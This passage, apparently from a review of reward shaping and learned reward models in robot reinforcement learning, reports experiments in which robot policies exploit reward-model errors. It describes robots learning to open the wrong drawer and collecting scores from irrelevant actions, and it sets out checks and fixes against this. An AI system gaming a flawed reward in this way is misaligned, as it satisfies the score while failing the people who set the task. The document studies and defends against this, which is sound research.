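| Trained model | Household, outcome only | Household, with potentials | Science, outcome only | Science, with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 60.5% | 51.6% | 55.4% |
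| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 53.6% | 43.0% | 46.1% |

The gains of 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points may not come entirely from the progress estimates. The method that used them gave each step its own credit, while outcome-only training gave every step in an attempt the same credit. The milestones also drew on a successful demonstration of each task, which the outcome-only learner did not have.

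### What a second discount buys

Zhao and colleagues chose a return in which the potentials do not cancel. The shaping reward uses γ = 0.99, but the return discounts by γρ, with ρ = 0.95. Because of this mismatch, the potential of the next state has a weight of 0.0495 in the return, and the weight shrinks by about 6% with each further step. The last state's potential also remains in the return.

With correct shaping and complete returns, the potential would act only as a baseline in the policy gradient. With ρ below 1, an action gets more credit if progress soon follows, even when the attempt fails later. An agent that finds the cup and then drops it can still learn that finding the cup was useful. In exchange, the method gives up policy invariance, and Zhao and colleagues state that it is not the classical policy-invariant construction.

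The optimal policy can change greatly. Suppose an attempt lasts 50 steps. One agent reaches a milestone worth 0.5 on its first step and then does nothing. Another shows no progress until the last step, when it completes the task. Their returns from the start are 0.42 and 0.10, so the agent that always fails gets the higher return. With ρ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero, the returns would be 0 and 0.61.

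Apart from the terminal potential, the method is equivalent to HuRL with λ fixed at 0.95, so the quality of the estimate limits the result. HuRL performs poorly when estimates are too high. A milestone ladder can produce such estimates because it records what the agent has already achieved, so an agent that has passed most milestones but can no longer finish still gets a high score. Zhao and colleagues did not vary ρ systematically, so their results do not show how much the mismatch contributed.

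### Scores added to success

Some robot trainers add a model's raw score to the reward for success, rather than the change in score between steps. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, which rewards the robot at every step for how closely the camera image matches the instruction. Irrelevant actions often earn small positive scores, and a robot can collect these instead of doing the task. The paper's method estimates the background level from the first 10,000 steps and suppresses scores below a threshold. This removes much of the noise, but a robot can still gain by staying in any state that scores above the threshold.

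*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores each attempt once, which prevents this accumulation. A success scores 1, and a failure scores between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its video resembles those of successful attempts in the same batch. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, the method raised average success on a set of simulated robot tasks from 48.9% to 99.2%.

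No failed attempt can outscore a success, but a policy that fails more often can still have the higher average. A policy that succeeds half the time and scores 0.9 on its failures averages 0.95, while one that succeeds 60% of the time and scores 0.1 on its failures averages only 0.64. A lower cap on failure scores would limit how much less often the higher-scoring policy could succeed. With a cap of 0.1, a policy would have to succeed at least 55.6% of the time to outscore one that succeeds 60% of the time.

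### Reward models for robots

Two general models go further and supply the whole reward. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models that take video of a complete attempt and rate the final state from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). Most recorded robot data shows successes, so they created examples of failure by cutting videos short or pairing them with different instructions. On a benchmark of 2,831 attempts, their larger model was off by 0.67 levels on average, the smallest error of the 22 models they compared.

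They then trained a robot arm on two tasks, with either a person or a model supplying the reward at the end of each attempt. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. They concluded that accuracy on recorded attempts is a good guide to a model's usefulness in training.

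In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For successful demonstrations, the model learns to predict progress that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Failed attempts have no progress labels, so it also learns to tell which of two videos shows the task done better. It outputs a progress score and a probability of success for each frame. When the model supplied the reward for a real robot arm, the arm's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the reward. Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to RoboReward's tendency to give top scores when the robot picked up the wrong object.

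### More successes and more wrong drawers

Robometer had the same weakness. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward was the probability of success that Robometer assigned at the end of the attempt. They trained a control group on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They counted a wrong-object failure when the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

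Training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measure raised success by 13.9 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The table gives the resulting rates and the results of tests on a real robot arm, which ran the policies from simulation without further training. Each real-arm row covers 120 trials.

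| Training reward | Success, simulation | Wrong object, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong object, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

On the real robot, policies trained with the two rewards differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures (95% interval about 4 to 25). Each of the three Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any policy in the control group.

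The problem occurred with more than one model and more than one way of using them. In simulation, RoboReward raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6. The training recipe that Liang and colleagues published for Robometer, which rewards progress at each step and stops when the model detects success, raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures by 11.1.

A trainer who watched only the success rate would have been satisfied, and the usual accuracy check would also have passed. On the starting policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures had achieved little and were easy to recognise. Against wrong-object failures alone, successes scored higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This qualifies Lee and colleagues' conclusion about accuracy, because an average over all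 failures can hide poor accuracy on the type of failure that training will make more common.

### Predicting which failures will grow

Trainers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. If β is the weight of that penalty and r is the reward for an attempt, the ideal policy scales each attempt's original probability in proportion to e^(r/β). When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of competing attempts.

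On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Successes score slightly higher than wrong-object failures, but both should become more common with training because both score far above the overall average.

The averages imply a score of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. In a rough calculation where every attempt receives the average score for its outcome and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30%, wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. The measured rates after training were 27%, 25% and 48%. This β is only illustrative and real training does not follow the formula exactly, but successes and wrong-object failures rose in both cases while other failures fell.

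When training optimizes the score more strongly, the highest scores matter most. In a restricted version of the experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered its movements. In one run, it settled on patterns that opened the wrong drawer. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

Luo and colleagues tested their rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore another cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one. Before training, they predicted that this error would grow in only one of three arrangements. Its rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

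The rule can therefore serve as a check before training. The trainer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt by outcome, and compares the average scores. This took 120 to 512 attempts per study, while one training run used 5,040. The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training.

### Removing the credit for the wrong object

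Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the program copies the final state and returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position. It then renders new images and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show the drawer where it started, so the robot gets no credit for moving it.

With this change, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's measure did. On the real robot, the resulting policies succeeded 18.3% of the time and had wrong-object failures 10.8% of the time. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the error disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

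Rendering the images again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

The repair works only where a program can reset the scene and identify the objects that should not matter. It would need changes for tasks where the robot must first move something out of the way. It also does not fix other errors in the reward model.

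### Training without a true reward

The estimates from the small image models were much worse than Robometer's, but they did less harm because they served only as a potential, while the true reward defined the task. When the experimenters reversed every comparison, the learner lost time at first but still learned to open the door. Robometer's score served as the reward itself, so its errors could change the goal. Although Robometer usually recognised success, training on its score taught robots to open the wrong drawer.

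Using Robometer's score as a potential would not help on its own. Correct shaping cannot replace a missing true reward, so some other source has to define success.

On a real robot, that source can be a person. Lee and colleagues' training runs lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so each run contained at least 86 attempts, a manageable number to judge by hand. The person's verdict can serve as the true reward, and a model's frame-by-frame score can serve as a potential that drops to zero at the end of each attempt. The robot would gain reward for moving towards the wrong drawer but lose it when the attempt ended.

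When there are too many attempts to label them all, a trainer can label a few hundred and train a classifier on them. Luo and colleagues did this with 384 simulated drawer attempts, including some by policies that had trained on flawed rewards. In a variant of the drawer task, training a policy on the classifier's output alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying that output by Robometer's score brought no further benefit. Such a classifier still only estimates success, so the policy may eventually learn to exploit its errors too.

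If a general model must supply the reward, the trainer can at least run Luo and colleagues' check first, with people labelling the videos. On the real robot's starting attempts, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have given a clear warning. Training more gently after such a warning would only delay the problem, since wrong-object failures kept increasing as the policy moved away from its starting point. The check covers only failures that someone thought to label and that the starting policy produces, so the trainer would need to repeat it on fresh attempts as the policy changes.
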